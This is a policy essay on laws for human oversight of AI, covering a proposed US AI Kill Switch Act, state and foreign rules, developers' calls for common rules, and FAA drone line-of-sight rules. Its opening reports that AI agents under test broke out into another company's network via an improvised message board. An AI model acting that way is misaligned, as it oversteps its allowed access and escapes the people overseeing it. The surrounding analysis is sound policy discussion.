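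A missing off switch does not seem to have been the main problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the test did not need to stop. The people on call misjudged the danger, and a duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism would not have changed their decision.

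The bill might not have applied to the breach. It counts an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began during a test, with a model that was not on sale.

The bill's definitions support a counterargument, because red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment and an agent inside another company's network has left it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was part of one test. OpenAI would presumably be a covered company because of its other products, but the bill also doesn't make clear whether its duties would then extend to the unreleased model, which OpenAI had not offered to anyone.

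Excluding tests makes sense because researchers need to provoke dangerous behaviour without triggering a federal shutdown. Lawmakers could protect this research and still end the exclusion as soon as a system affects computers outside the test.

### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism comes from O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*. The Clipper chip was an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993, with built-in access for the government. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit this access. O'Grady fears that attackers would likewise target a mandatory kill switch, while banks, power grids and water systems are coming to depend on AI agents.

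The analogy fits hosted models poorly. The Clipper chip gave the government a way into other people's devices, whereas under the bill the department would order a company to turn off its own servers, which anyone who runs a hosted model can already do. O'Grady acknowledges that the Clipper chip threatened secrecy and the bill threatens availability. The threat to availability is more serious, because one mistaken or malicious shutdown could affect thousands of businesses at once. The bill requires the department to consider this risk but does not require companies to provide a backup.

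A second objection is that American companies could lose foreign customers. O'Grady expects foreign governments to avoid American agents if Washington can have them shut down, and notes that Europe is already trying to depend less on US technology.

The US government has already used a similar power without the bill. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent framework for using it. The bill would at least specify triggers, deadlines and a route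 to court. It would not repeal the export powers, so the government could still use them to cut off foreign buyers.

The June order also shows that a shutdown achieves little when substitutes exist. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that, around the time of the ban, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released comparable models that anyone could download. It notes that this does not prove they were equal to Mythos, but customers who lost access to Anthropic's models still had an alternative.

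O'Grady also considers revenue and computing power poor measures of how dangerous a system is, since a small company might well build a dangerous agent on a cheap model. The thresholds do spare small firms, and the department could adjust them each year, but O'Grady also objects that the cybersecurity agency would have too much discretion. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, likewise find it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The bill names the person who decides, but its broad definition of loss of control leaves the other two questions largely to that person's judgement.

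Supporters argue that the bill would help the industry. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers their competitors cannot. If that is true, companies have a reason to install the controls without a law, unless customers cannot tell which controls work.

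The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to introduce it again. A second attempt would have a better chance because Lieu will by then be one of the leaders of a Democratic majority in the House. Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* that Lieu also described plans on 1 December for a separate bill on AI safety testing and disclosure.

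### American state laws

*AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, cites California, New York and Illinois laws for the largest AI developers as examples of AI oversight. Oversight here means scrutiny of companies by the public and regulators, rather than human oversight of the models. None of the laws requires a company to be able to shut down its models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight while the company uses it internally. A company can be fined for not following its own framework, so a voluntary promise to maintain an off switch becomes enforceable once the company includes it there. Developers must also report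 critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a shutdown capability, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the New York law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. SB 315 does not require a shutdown procedure, but auditors could check whether one exists if a developer has promised it.

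California's law covers some activity that the federal bill would miss. Its duties depend on who trained a model and how much the company earns overall, so they also apply to a large company that only publishes a model's weights or uses the model internally.

### South Korea and China

South Korea has required human oversight of "high-impact" AI since 22 January 2026. Article 34 of its AI Basic Act requires businesses that supply such AI to provide for human management and supervision, along with risk management, explanations and measures to protect users. High-impact uses include medical devices, hiring, loan decisions, transport and energy supply. The duty applies to companies that develop AI or build it into their products and services, not to people who only use them. The Act covers foreign companies whose conduct affects Korean users, but excludes AI used only for defence or national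 security.

Article 34 does not require a stop button. The government can order a company to suspend or correct a violation and can fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for ignoring the order, but it promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The order matters more than the fine, which would hardly deter a large company.

Chinese rules focus on content. Provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require online services to have a mechanism for manual intervention and to let users turn off algorithmic recommendations. Under the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also restrict or cut off anyone who uses its service to break the law. These duties resemble the American bill's requirement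 to suspend risky accounts, but they do not require a provider to be able to halt an agent that has escaped human control.

China's 2023 generative AI measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses loss of control, but is guidance with no penalties.

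| Law | Duty | Who is bound | Who is not | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design for human oversight, override and stopping | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of other systems; military AI; older systems with unchanged designs | 2 December 2027 (sensitive uses); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Assign competent overseers, monitor, suspend risky use | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Personal users; users of other systems | Same dates |
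| US AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Be able to stop inference, cut access and shut down; obey emergency orders | Companies with $500 million in revenue from a system that cost over $100 million in computing and that they offer as a service | Internal and non-commercial use; probably companies that only publish weights | None; in committee. Rules due 90 days after enactment |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents. No shutdown duty | Developers of the largest models; framework only above $500 million in revenue | Developers below the computing threshold | January 2026 |
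| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents. No shutdown duty | Large developers with over $500 million in revenue | Smaller developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure, incident reports and annual audits. No shutdown duty | Large developers | Smaller developers | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 34 | Human management and supervision | Businesses that supply high-impact AI | Mere users; defence and national security AI | 22 January 2026 |
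| China's algorithm provisions | Manual intervention; an off option for users | Online services that use recommendation algorithms in mainland China | Services outside mainland China | March 2022 |
| China's generative AI measures | Stop illegal output; restrict or cut off offending users | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | Organisations that do not serve that public | August 2023 |

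## Do AI developers want a common rule, and why?

If a company loses customers by keeping AI under control, it will probably back away from precautions it promised to take alone and ask for rules that also bind its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this since 2025. But a company that only wanted to burden its smaller competitors would also ask for rules.

### Promises that depend on rivals

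Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

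Anthropic described its reason for wanting a common rule as a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet, so it was responding to a disadvantage it expected but had not measured.

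Anthropic replaced its old commitment to pause with promises that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and again delay if necessary. In both cases a delay has relatively little downside, because no careless rival could exploit it. Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race against even one careless rival, where the downside would be greatest. If it went ahead in such a race and justified this mainly by the risks that other developers create anyway, its board and the trust that helps govern the company would have to approve.

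These promises resemble the safety pledges that Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled, in which careful developers took precautions only if their rival had also signed. But these promises are harder to enforce, because Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition when it announced the change. It said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the strictest safeguards would be very hard to achieve alone. The last difficulty is partly technical. Anthropic cited a RAND report which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible, and a law that bound its rivals would not change that. Anthropic had already introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at what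 it called "reasonable costs". An executive put more weight on competition, telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor).

OpenAI had adopted a similar exception in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a high-risk system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. If the rival's safeguards were very weak, that last condition alone would allow a large reduction. The framework lists human oversight of a model's actions among the possible safeguards, so the exception could affect oversight too.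 The exception is weaker evidence of a penalty than an actual reduction would be, because it shows only that OpenAI expected a careless rival might put it under pressure.

### Companies that slowed down anyway

Both companies have slowed down alone, although the simplest version of the theory predicts that no company will. OpenAI paused training on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI says the pause puts it at a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). In the earlier example of two firms, a firm keeps oversight without a law if dropping it would harm the firm enough, and a widely reported breach makes that harm look larger.

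Anthropic announced its own delays in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, lists them:

- It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.
- It stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

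Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the six-week delay to allow time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He said that no particular incident had prompted it.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is willing to wait 14 days alone, only 16% to 23% of the time it would accept if its leading rivals had to wait too. One would expect such a gap if waiting alone puts a company at a disadvantage. But Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment, so Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Asking for 90 days also commits Anthropic to nothing if Congress never passes the law. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days almost worthless as protection.

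Investors did not seem alarmed by the delays. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, although one morning's price is weak evidence about the long-run cost.

Caution can also help a developer recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. But publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than halting training, so a good reputation may be enough reason to do the first but not the second.

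### What the developers asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Willison reports had 1,324 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma.

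The letter is not independent evidence of what employees think of their employers' strategy, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The letter is also about the pace of development. According to the text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strengthening oversight is one of several things people could do with the extra time.

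Amodei's November essay proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. He opposes stopping AI development altogether. Parekh summarises the five parts of the plan:

| Proposed rule | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use | Scrutiny of the company |
| Tests by the government or licensed auditors, with power to block training or release | Scrutiny of the company, and pace if a model fails |
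| Outside evaluators inside the company, with access like an employee's | Scrutiny of the company |
| A waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next one | Pace |
| Capability thresholds that a model may pass only with matching gains in safety and security | Pace |

None of these rules would require a person to approve an AI system's actions or a company to install an off switch. The tests might still detect a system that resists correction. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei had already called for mandatory testing for loss of control.

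Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Most of the proposal concerns the pace of development, but OpenAI wants the first check to examine how well people can monitor a model. This is the part closest to human oversight, although people who can monitor a system may not be able to override it. OpenAI has not specified the first limit or what a developer would have to do to pass the check.

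The appeals are therefore better evidence that slowing down puts developers at a disadvantage than that human oversight does. They include no request for an off switch, which is unsurprising because providers of hosted models can already turn those models off.

If the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, rivals should welcome a common rule. Many did when Amodei first proposed a slowdown in September. Parekh writes that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all sides, did not. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the more detailed plan in November was poorly received outside Anthropic. A company can agree in principle without committing to much, but a draft law specifies what it would have to give up. Developers also worry about falling behind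 China, which an American law alone would not prevent.

### The regulatory capture argument

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry instead of the public, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is that large developers want rules that smaller or open-weight competitors cannot afford to follow. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn such accusations before.

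Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious for a different reason. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and wants it regulated, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when it proposed a slowdown.

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983 how a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. If the rule raises rivals' costs by more, they may have to charge higher prices, shrink or close, and the firm can take their customers.

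If audits, reports and a shutdown mechanism cost every AI company $5 million a year, a firm with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on them, while a firm with $10 million would spend 50%. The small firm would probably close. If the large firm then won all of the small firm's sales and kept 60 cents of each dollar as profit, it would gain $6 million and be $1 million better off than without the rule. If ten such rivals closed, it would be $55 million better off, even if the rule prevented no accidents.

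The result depends on the cost being fixed, so the capture argument is stronger for audits and paperwork than for an approval duty, which costs large and small firms a similar share of their revenue.

### What revenue thresholds leave open

A law can protect small firms by exempting them. If the duty starts at $500 million in revenue, as it would under the AI Kill Switch Act, the cost in the example never exceeds 1% of a covered firm's revenue. Anthropic writes in its scaling policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. This counts against the simplest version of the capture argument, since a company that wanted to drive out start-ups would have little reason to want them exempted.

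But a leading company may fear larger challengers more than start-ups. A challenger with $500 million in revenue would pay 1% of it, or $5 million, to comply, while the same amount would be only 0.01% of revenue for a leader with $50 billion. The threshold also discourages firms just below it from growing. If a firm with $499 million in revenue keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $25 million in sales to cover the cost of complying.

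A revenue threshold also doesn't help covered open-weight developers if they cannot perform the duty, such as shutting down copies that other people run. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to Willison, but it also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. A crackdown might prevent misuse and would also protect Anthropic from cheaper imitators.

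Exemptions also keep the playing field uneven, because covered firms still compete with exempt ones. A higher threshold makes regulatory capture less likely but leaves covered firms at a greater competitive disadvantage.

### Why statements cannot settle the motive

Anthropic's retreat from a promise in February is better evidence of a competitive penalty for caution than any of the appeals for a common rule. Dropping a promise doesn't burden smaller rivals, so regulatory capture can't explain it. A wish to save money could explain it even without competitors, but Anthropic kept its promises for cases where rivals are absent or careful, which suggests that competition mattered. Neither company has published an estimate of the customers or revenue it lost through caution, so the size of the penalty is unknown.

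AI developers' appeals for a common rule are hard to interpret because a company that suffers from careless rivals and a company that wants to exclude small ones would make the same request, and one company can have both motives. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between moral and self-interested supporters of a regulation "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds and the bootleggers who profited from them.

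The details of a proposal are better evidence of its author's motives than the reasons the author gives. Amodei's waiting period applies to models much stronger than earlier ones, so it would often restrict the leader first and give others time to catch up. A leading company that wanted only to protect its position would be unlikely to propose it. His capability thresholds could have the opposite effect, since a company with a large safety staff can pass them more easily than a challenger. The companies' lobbying once Congress drafts a bill would be even better evidence, especially if they support duties that burden them more than their rivals.

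## Did the US line-of-sight rule drive drone delivery abroad?

American regulation pushed some of Amazon's drone testing abroad in 2014 and 2015, but slow permits seem to have mattered more than the line-of-sight rule. The rule had a greater effect on deliveries, because it made them too expensive. Deliveries to American customers have to be flown in the United States, so that business could not move abroad, and it stayed small until the regulator relaxed the rule.

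A line-of-sight rule requires a person to watch a drone with their own eyes for the whole flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first included this requirement in the individual permits that companies needed to fly drones commercially. In 2016 it added the requirement to Part 107, a general regulation for small drones. Either the pilot or a network of observers must keep the drone continuously in view, according to *Beyond Line of Sight* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

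A drone has no pilot on board to watch for other aircraft and steer around them, and it can lose its radio link to the ground. The FAA cited both dangers when it put off deciding on flights beyond the operator's sight.

### Why the duty defeats delivery

In *Testimony of Paul Misener* (2015), Amazon's vice-president for global public policy told a Senate subcommittee that the company planned to deliver packages within 30 minutes, over distances of ten miles or more. If a person can keep a small drone in sight for half a mile, a depot with one watcher can serve only the 0.8 square miles around it, and many customers in that area could easily walk to the depot. A depot whose drones can fly ten miles out can serve 314 square miles, 400 times as much.

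Extra observers extend the range, but they are expensive. Each covers a mile of the route, half a mile in either direction, so a ten-mile route needs ten of them. *Amazon Conducts Drone Testing in Canada While U.S. Laws Move Slowly* (Weiss, 2015) gives the planned speed as 50 mph, so a round trip takes 24 minutes and one drone makes 2.5 deliveries an hour. If each observer earns $20 an hour, every delivery costs $80 in observers' wages alone. Amazon could send several drones along the route one behind another, but if each observer can follow only one at a time, the cost still can't fall below about $8. Even that would take a steady stream of orders from people who live along the same route.

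If the drones avoid obstacles by themselves and one person supervises 20 of them, together they make 50 deliveries an hour, at 40 cents in wages each. The figure of 20 is only an illustration, but it shows why Amazon wanted to fly drones beyond the operator's sight and to let one operator oversee several at once. Misener asked a House committee for permission to do both in a second *Testimony of Paul Misener* (2015).

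The duty interferes much less with testing. Amazon wanted to know how its designs coped with wind, turbulence, rain and temperature changes, and engineers can learn a lot about that within half a mile. They need to send a drone out of sight only to test long flights.

### The moves abroad

In July 2014 Amazon asked the FAA for permission to test drones outdoors near Seattle, where one of its laboratories was developing them for Prime Air, its drone delivery programme. It was still waiting on 7 December, when it wrote to the agency again. Fortune's *Upset with regulations, Amazon warns it could move drone tests abroad* (2014) reports Amazon's warning in the letter that without approval it would have to keep expanding its drone research in other countries.

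Amazon had already begun outdoor tests in countries whose rules it considered more supportive. But it said it would rather test in the United States, where it was advertising dozens of Prime Air jobs. The US government had set up six official test sites, none of them near Seattle, and Amazon told the FAA that relying on them alone would be impractical.

One of the foreign sites was in British Columbia, about 2,000 feet from the American border. Weiss, citing The Guardian, writes that Amazon moved much of its testing there. The company also had a research centre in Cambridge, England, according to *Where can Amazon legally fly its drones?* (Morris, 2015). In February 2016 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, confirmed that the company was testing in Canada, the UK and the Netherlands (Vanian, 2016, *Amazon's Drone Testing Takes Flight In Yet Another Country*).

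Google tested its Project Wing delivery drones in Queensland, Australia, in 2014. Morris describes Australia as welcoming to such trials. This is consistent with the idea that American rules drove Google away, but doesn't establish it.

Zipline, a Californian company, started its first regular service in Rwanda in October 2016, carrying blood to hospitals. American rules are an even less certain explanation here. Rwanda's government wanted the service and paid for it, and drones save more time where roads are poor. Zipline might well have started there even if the FAA had let it fly anywhere in the United States.

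Some early foreign trials involved no relocation. Germany's DHL flew parcels to the German island of Juist, and China's Alibaba delivered tea by drone to 450 customers in China during a three-day trial. Morris adds that none of the countries with trials had approved widespread drone delivery. Misener told the Senate the same about every country where Amazon had warehouses. So in 2015 Amazon could test its drones abroad but could not yet run its planned delivery business there.

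### Slow permits or the watching duty?

Canada had the same line-of-sight requirement that the FAA was proposing, as Morris points out, and reportedly applied it to Amazon's tests. The two countries differed in other ways:

| | United States, March 2015 | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Must someone keep the drone in sight? | Yes | Yes |
| Time to get permission | Over half a year | Reportedly weeks |
| What the permission covered | One model | A category of drones |
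| Operator's qualifications | Private pilot's certificate and medical certificate | No certificate for drones under 55 pounds |

Moving 2,000 feet across the border changed neither the weather nor the duty to watch the drone, so that duty cannot explain Amazon's move, but the difference in permits can. Misener said that Amazon had never waited more than one or two months to start testing in another country. On 19 March 2015, the FAA approved a model that Amazon had already stopped flying, and the next day Amazon applied to fly a newer one.

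The American permit covered only one design, which made the delay worse. If each permit takes seven months and engineers replace the design every three, the company can never test its current drone. A permit for a whole category of drones avoids this problem, even if it takes just as long.

Misener was lobbying for looser rules, so he had reason to make the FAA look slow. But his account fits the dates of Amazon's application and the FAA's approval, and the terms of the permit come from the FAA itself. The pilot's certificate is harder to classify because it concerns who may watch the drone, so it is arguably part of the oversight duty. Requiring the certificate made tests more expensive but didn't prevent them.

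Amazon distinguished its complaint about permit delays from its complaint about the line-of-sight rule. In written answers in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Questions for the Record* (2015), Misener said that the United States was catching up on test permits but remained behind in planning for automated flights beyond the operator's sight.

The FAA gave Amazon another permission in April 2015, and in June Misener told the House committee that the agency had streamlined its approvals and that Amazon was testing at home as well as abroad. The FAA still required Amazon to fly by day and within an operator's sight. Eight months later, Bezos named three countries where Amazon was still testing, which may mean that delay was not its only reason for testing abroad. Amazon may have stayed because it had already paid for sites and staff, or because it hoped those countries would let it fly out of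 sight sooner.

Delay also affected competition inside the United States. Congress had told the FAA to make room for drones in American airspace by September 2015, and the agency missed the deadline by almost a year. *Grounding Innovation* (Ravich, 2018) argues that unscrupulous operators flew anyway and made money while conscientious companies waited. Ravich, a former general counsel of the drone company PrecisionHawk, would prefer to let commercial drones fly by default and punish careless operators afterwards. Whether or not that remedy is right, a rule that the authorities don't enforce puts law-abiding firms at the competitive disadvantage that a common rule is supposed to remove.

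### What Britain relaxed in 2016

In July 2016 the UK's Civil Aviation Authority allowed Amazon to test flights beyond the operator's sight in rural and suburban areas. Amazon could also have one person operate several highly automated drones, and test sensors meant to help them avoid obstacles. The permission relaxed the line-of-sight requirement in both of the ways Misener had requested from Congress a year earlier, but it covered only Amazon's trials, not drone delivery in general. Britain had already made smaller exceptions. Morris mentions an independent test site in Wales with permission for limited long-range flights.

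Amazon made its first delivery to a customer near Cambridge that December. In the United States, Part 107 had taken effect in August and kept the line-of-sight rule. The rule is a better explanation here than in Canada, because Britain had lifted the restriction that still applied in the United States.

Even so, the US line-of-sight rule did not prevent every delivery. Earlier in 2016, the convenience-store chain 7-Eleven and the drone maker Flirtey had delivered a chicken sandwich, doughnuts and coffee to a home in Nevada, which Ravich describes as the first commercial drone delivery in the United States. A company can have people watch the drone for a demonstration, but their wages make it hard to build a business that way.

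Relaxing the duty didn't produce a delivery business in Britain either. The Cambridge trial never grew into a regular service, and WIRED reported in 2021 that Amazon had cut more than 100 jobs in its British drone operation. If the line-of-sight duty had been the main obstacle, Amazon should have made faster progress in Britain after it was relaxed. The aircraft may not have been reliable enough, or the flights may have cost too much even without observers.

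It is less clear what became of Amazon's Canadian and Dutch test sites. Project Wing, by then a separate company called Wing, opened a regular delivery service in Canberra in 2019. Zipline kept its Rwandan service and expanded to other countries. *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, reports that Zipline had made more than one million commercial deliveries on four continents by April 2024, some of them under FAA waivers and test programmes.

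### How delivery reached American customers

The FAA approved American drone delivery companies one at a time. Part 107 let companies apply for a waiver to fly beyond the operator's sight, but not if they were carrying other people's goods for payment. For that, a delivery company needed an air-carrier certificate, like a small charter airline. Wing became the first drone operator to receive one in April 2019, the same month Australia approved its Canberra service.

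In 2023, the FAA issued exemptions for flights beyond the operator's sight, and by 2025 it had certified seven drone carriers (FAA, *Drone Normalization*, 2026). Amazon began delivering to customers in California and Texas in late 2022. In August 2026, it was expanding the service to nearly 500 American cities (Gunn, *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities*, 2026).

This history fits the difference between origin and destination rules. The line-of-sight rule applies to flights in American airspace. It works like an origin rule for companies testing drones, because they can test abroad and bring the results home, but like a destination rule for companies serving American customers. Amazon could move its tests to Canada, an example of what Adam Thierer calls "innovation arbitrage", but it could not serve its American customers from there.

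The FAA worries about companies leaving. *Drone Normalization* promises that new rules will encourage the industry to invest in American drones instead of shifting its investments abroad. The report blames bureaucracy in particular and doesn't estimate how much investment has left. It also promotes a new rule, so it is better evidence that the threat of relocation influenced the FAA than that relocation was common.

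Exemptions for individual companies also made competition less equal. In the earlier example, an exempt company pays 40 cents in wages for each delivery, while a rival that still needs observers pays at least $8. The rival might be just as safe but still waiting for its exemption.

Exemptions also make it harder to separate the effects of the duty from those of the delay in waiving it. When a regulator waives a duty case by case, a company must comply until it gets its waiver. Slow approval therefore makes the duty stricter than it looks on paper, while quick approval can almost abolish it. One can still tell the two effects apart in Canada, where Amazon had the same duty but a shorter wait, but in the American delivery market after 2016 they were combined.

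### A supervisor instead of a watcher

On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed a general replacement called Part 108. It would let companies fly drones beyond anyone's sight, normally no higher than 400 feet. The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load, 24 times the limit for a small drone under Part 107 (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*).

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight") describes two oversight roles. An operations supervisor would be responsible for safety, security and staff training, and flight coordinators would oversee the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. Software would do most of the watching for other aircraft. Approved data services would help keep drones away from each other and from crewed aircraft, and each drone would detect and avoid aircraft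 that broadcast their positions.

The proposal would replace continuous watching with something close to an override duty. A coordinator could follow several drones on a screen, so a company would no longer need more staff for every extra mile. The savings would depend on how many drones each coordinator may handle. The proposal sets no general limit, and the FAA would judge each request to fly several at once individually.

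Some operators object that Part 108 would leave people with too little control. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the public comments, explains that coordinators would send high-level commands through an automated system and could not fly the drone directly. Commenters argued that this would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground companies whose skilled pilots now fly by hand. Those companies would face the reverse of the usual problem, because the law would stop them from keeping more human control than their rivals.

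Others doubt that Part 108 would reduce the paperwork, because the FAA would have to approve every area where a company intends to fly. The Drone Service Providers Alliance and other operators told the agency that this amounts to another waiver system, which is what Part 108 is supposed to replace. If they are right, companies would still face delays even without the line-of-sight requirement.

Part 108 could also push out small operators for reasons largely unrelated to human oversight. Many of them would need a formal safety management system, which a large company can more easily afford. The proposal would also exclude drones from countries that have no airworthiness agreement with the United States covering unmanned aircraft. No such agreement existed at the time of the comments, and most drones in use were foreign-made. If small operators close after the rule takes effect, these provisions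 may be the cause.

The FAA had not published the final rule by 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the rule since 10 July. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reported that its contents were not yet public, so the FAA may have changed any of the provisions above. The agency had published the proposal almost a year late, and an executive order had called for the final rule by February 2026.

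### Did safety suffer?

The foreign tests offer little evidence either way. Misener described Amazon's test sites as relatively rural and its drones as low-risk, and a small number of flights over farmland would probably cause few accidents under any rule. Any danger did move from people near Seattle to people in British Columbia and Cambridgeshire, who had no say in how the FAA handled applications. Testing in the US carried risks too. In 2021 an Amazon drone crashed during a test in Oregon and started a fire that burned more than 20 acres.

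The bigger question is how drones serving ordinary customers would avoid other aircraft without observers on the ground. An observer can notice any aircraft, whether or not it carries electronics. Under the proposed Part 108, drones would have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their positions only around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of such an aircraft would often have to give way to the drone.

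Pilots' groups, crop sprayers and balloonists consider this dangerous because the proposal also forbids drones to broadcast on the system that pilots use to see one another. A pilot could have to give way to a small drone that does not appear on any cockpit screen. Some drone manufacturers reply that detecting silent aircraft is technically unrealistic and that more crewed aircraft should carry transmitters. CSIS largely sides with the pilots on this point, arguing that the number of people on the ground is a poor guide to the risk of a midair collision, since helicopters and crop sprayers often fly low over empty country. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026, and Ryan reports that government auditors later found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions.

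Software can also miss obstacles other than aircraft. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Cranes don't broadcast their position, but a person watching the route might well have seen this one.

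## Did safety-driver and permit rules move self-driving vehicles between states?

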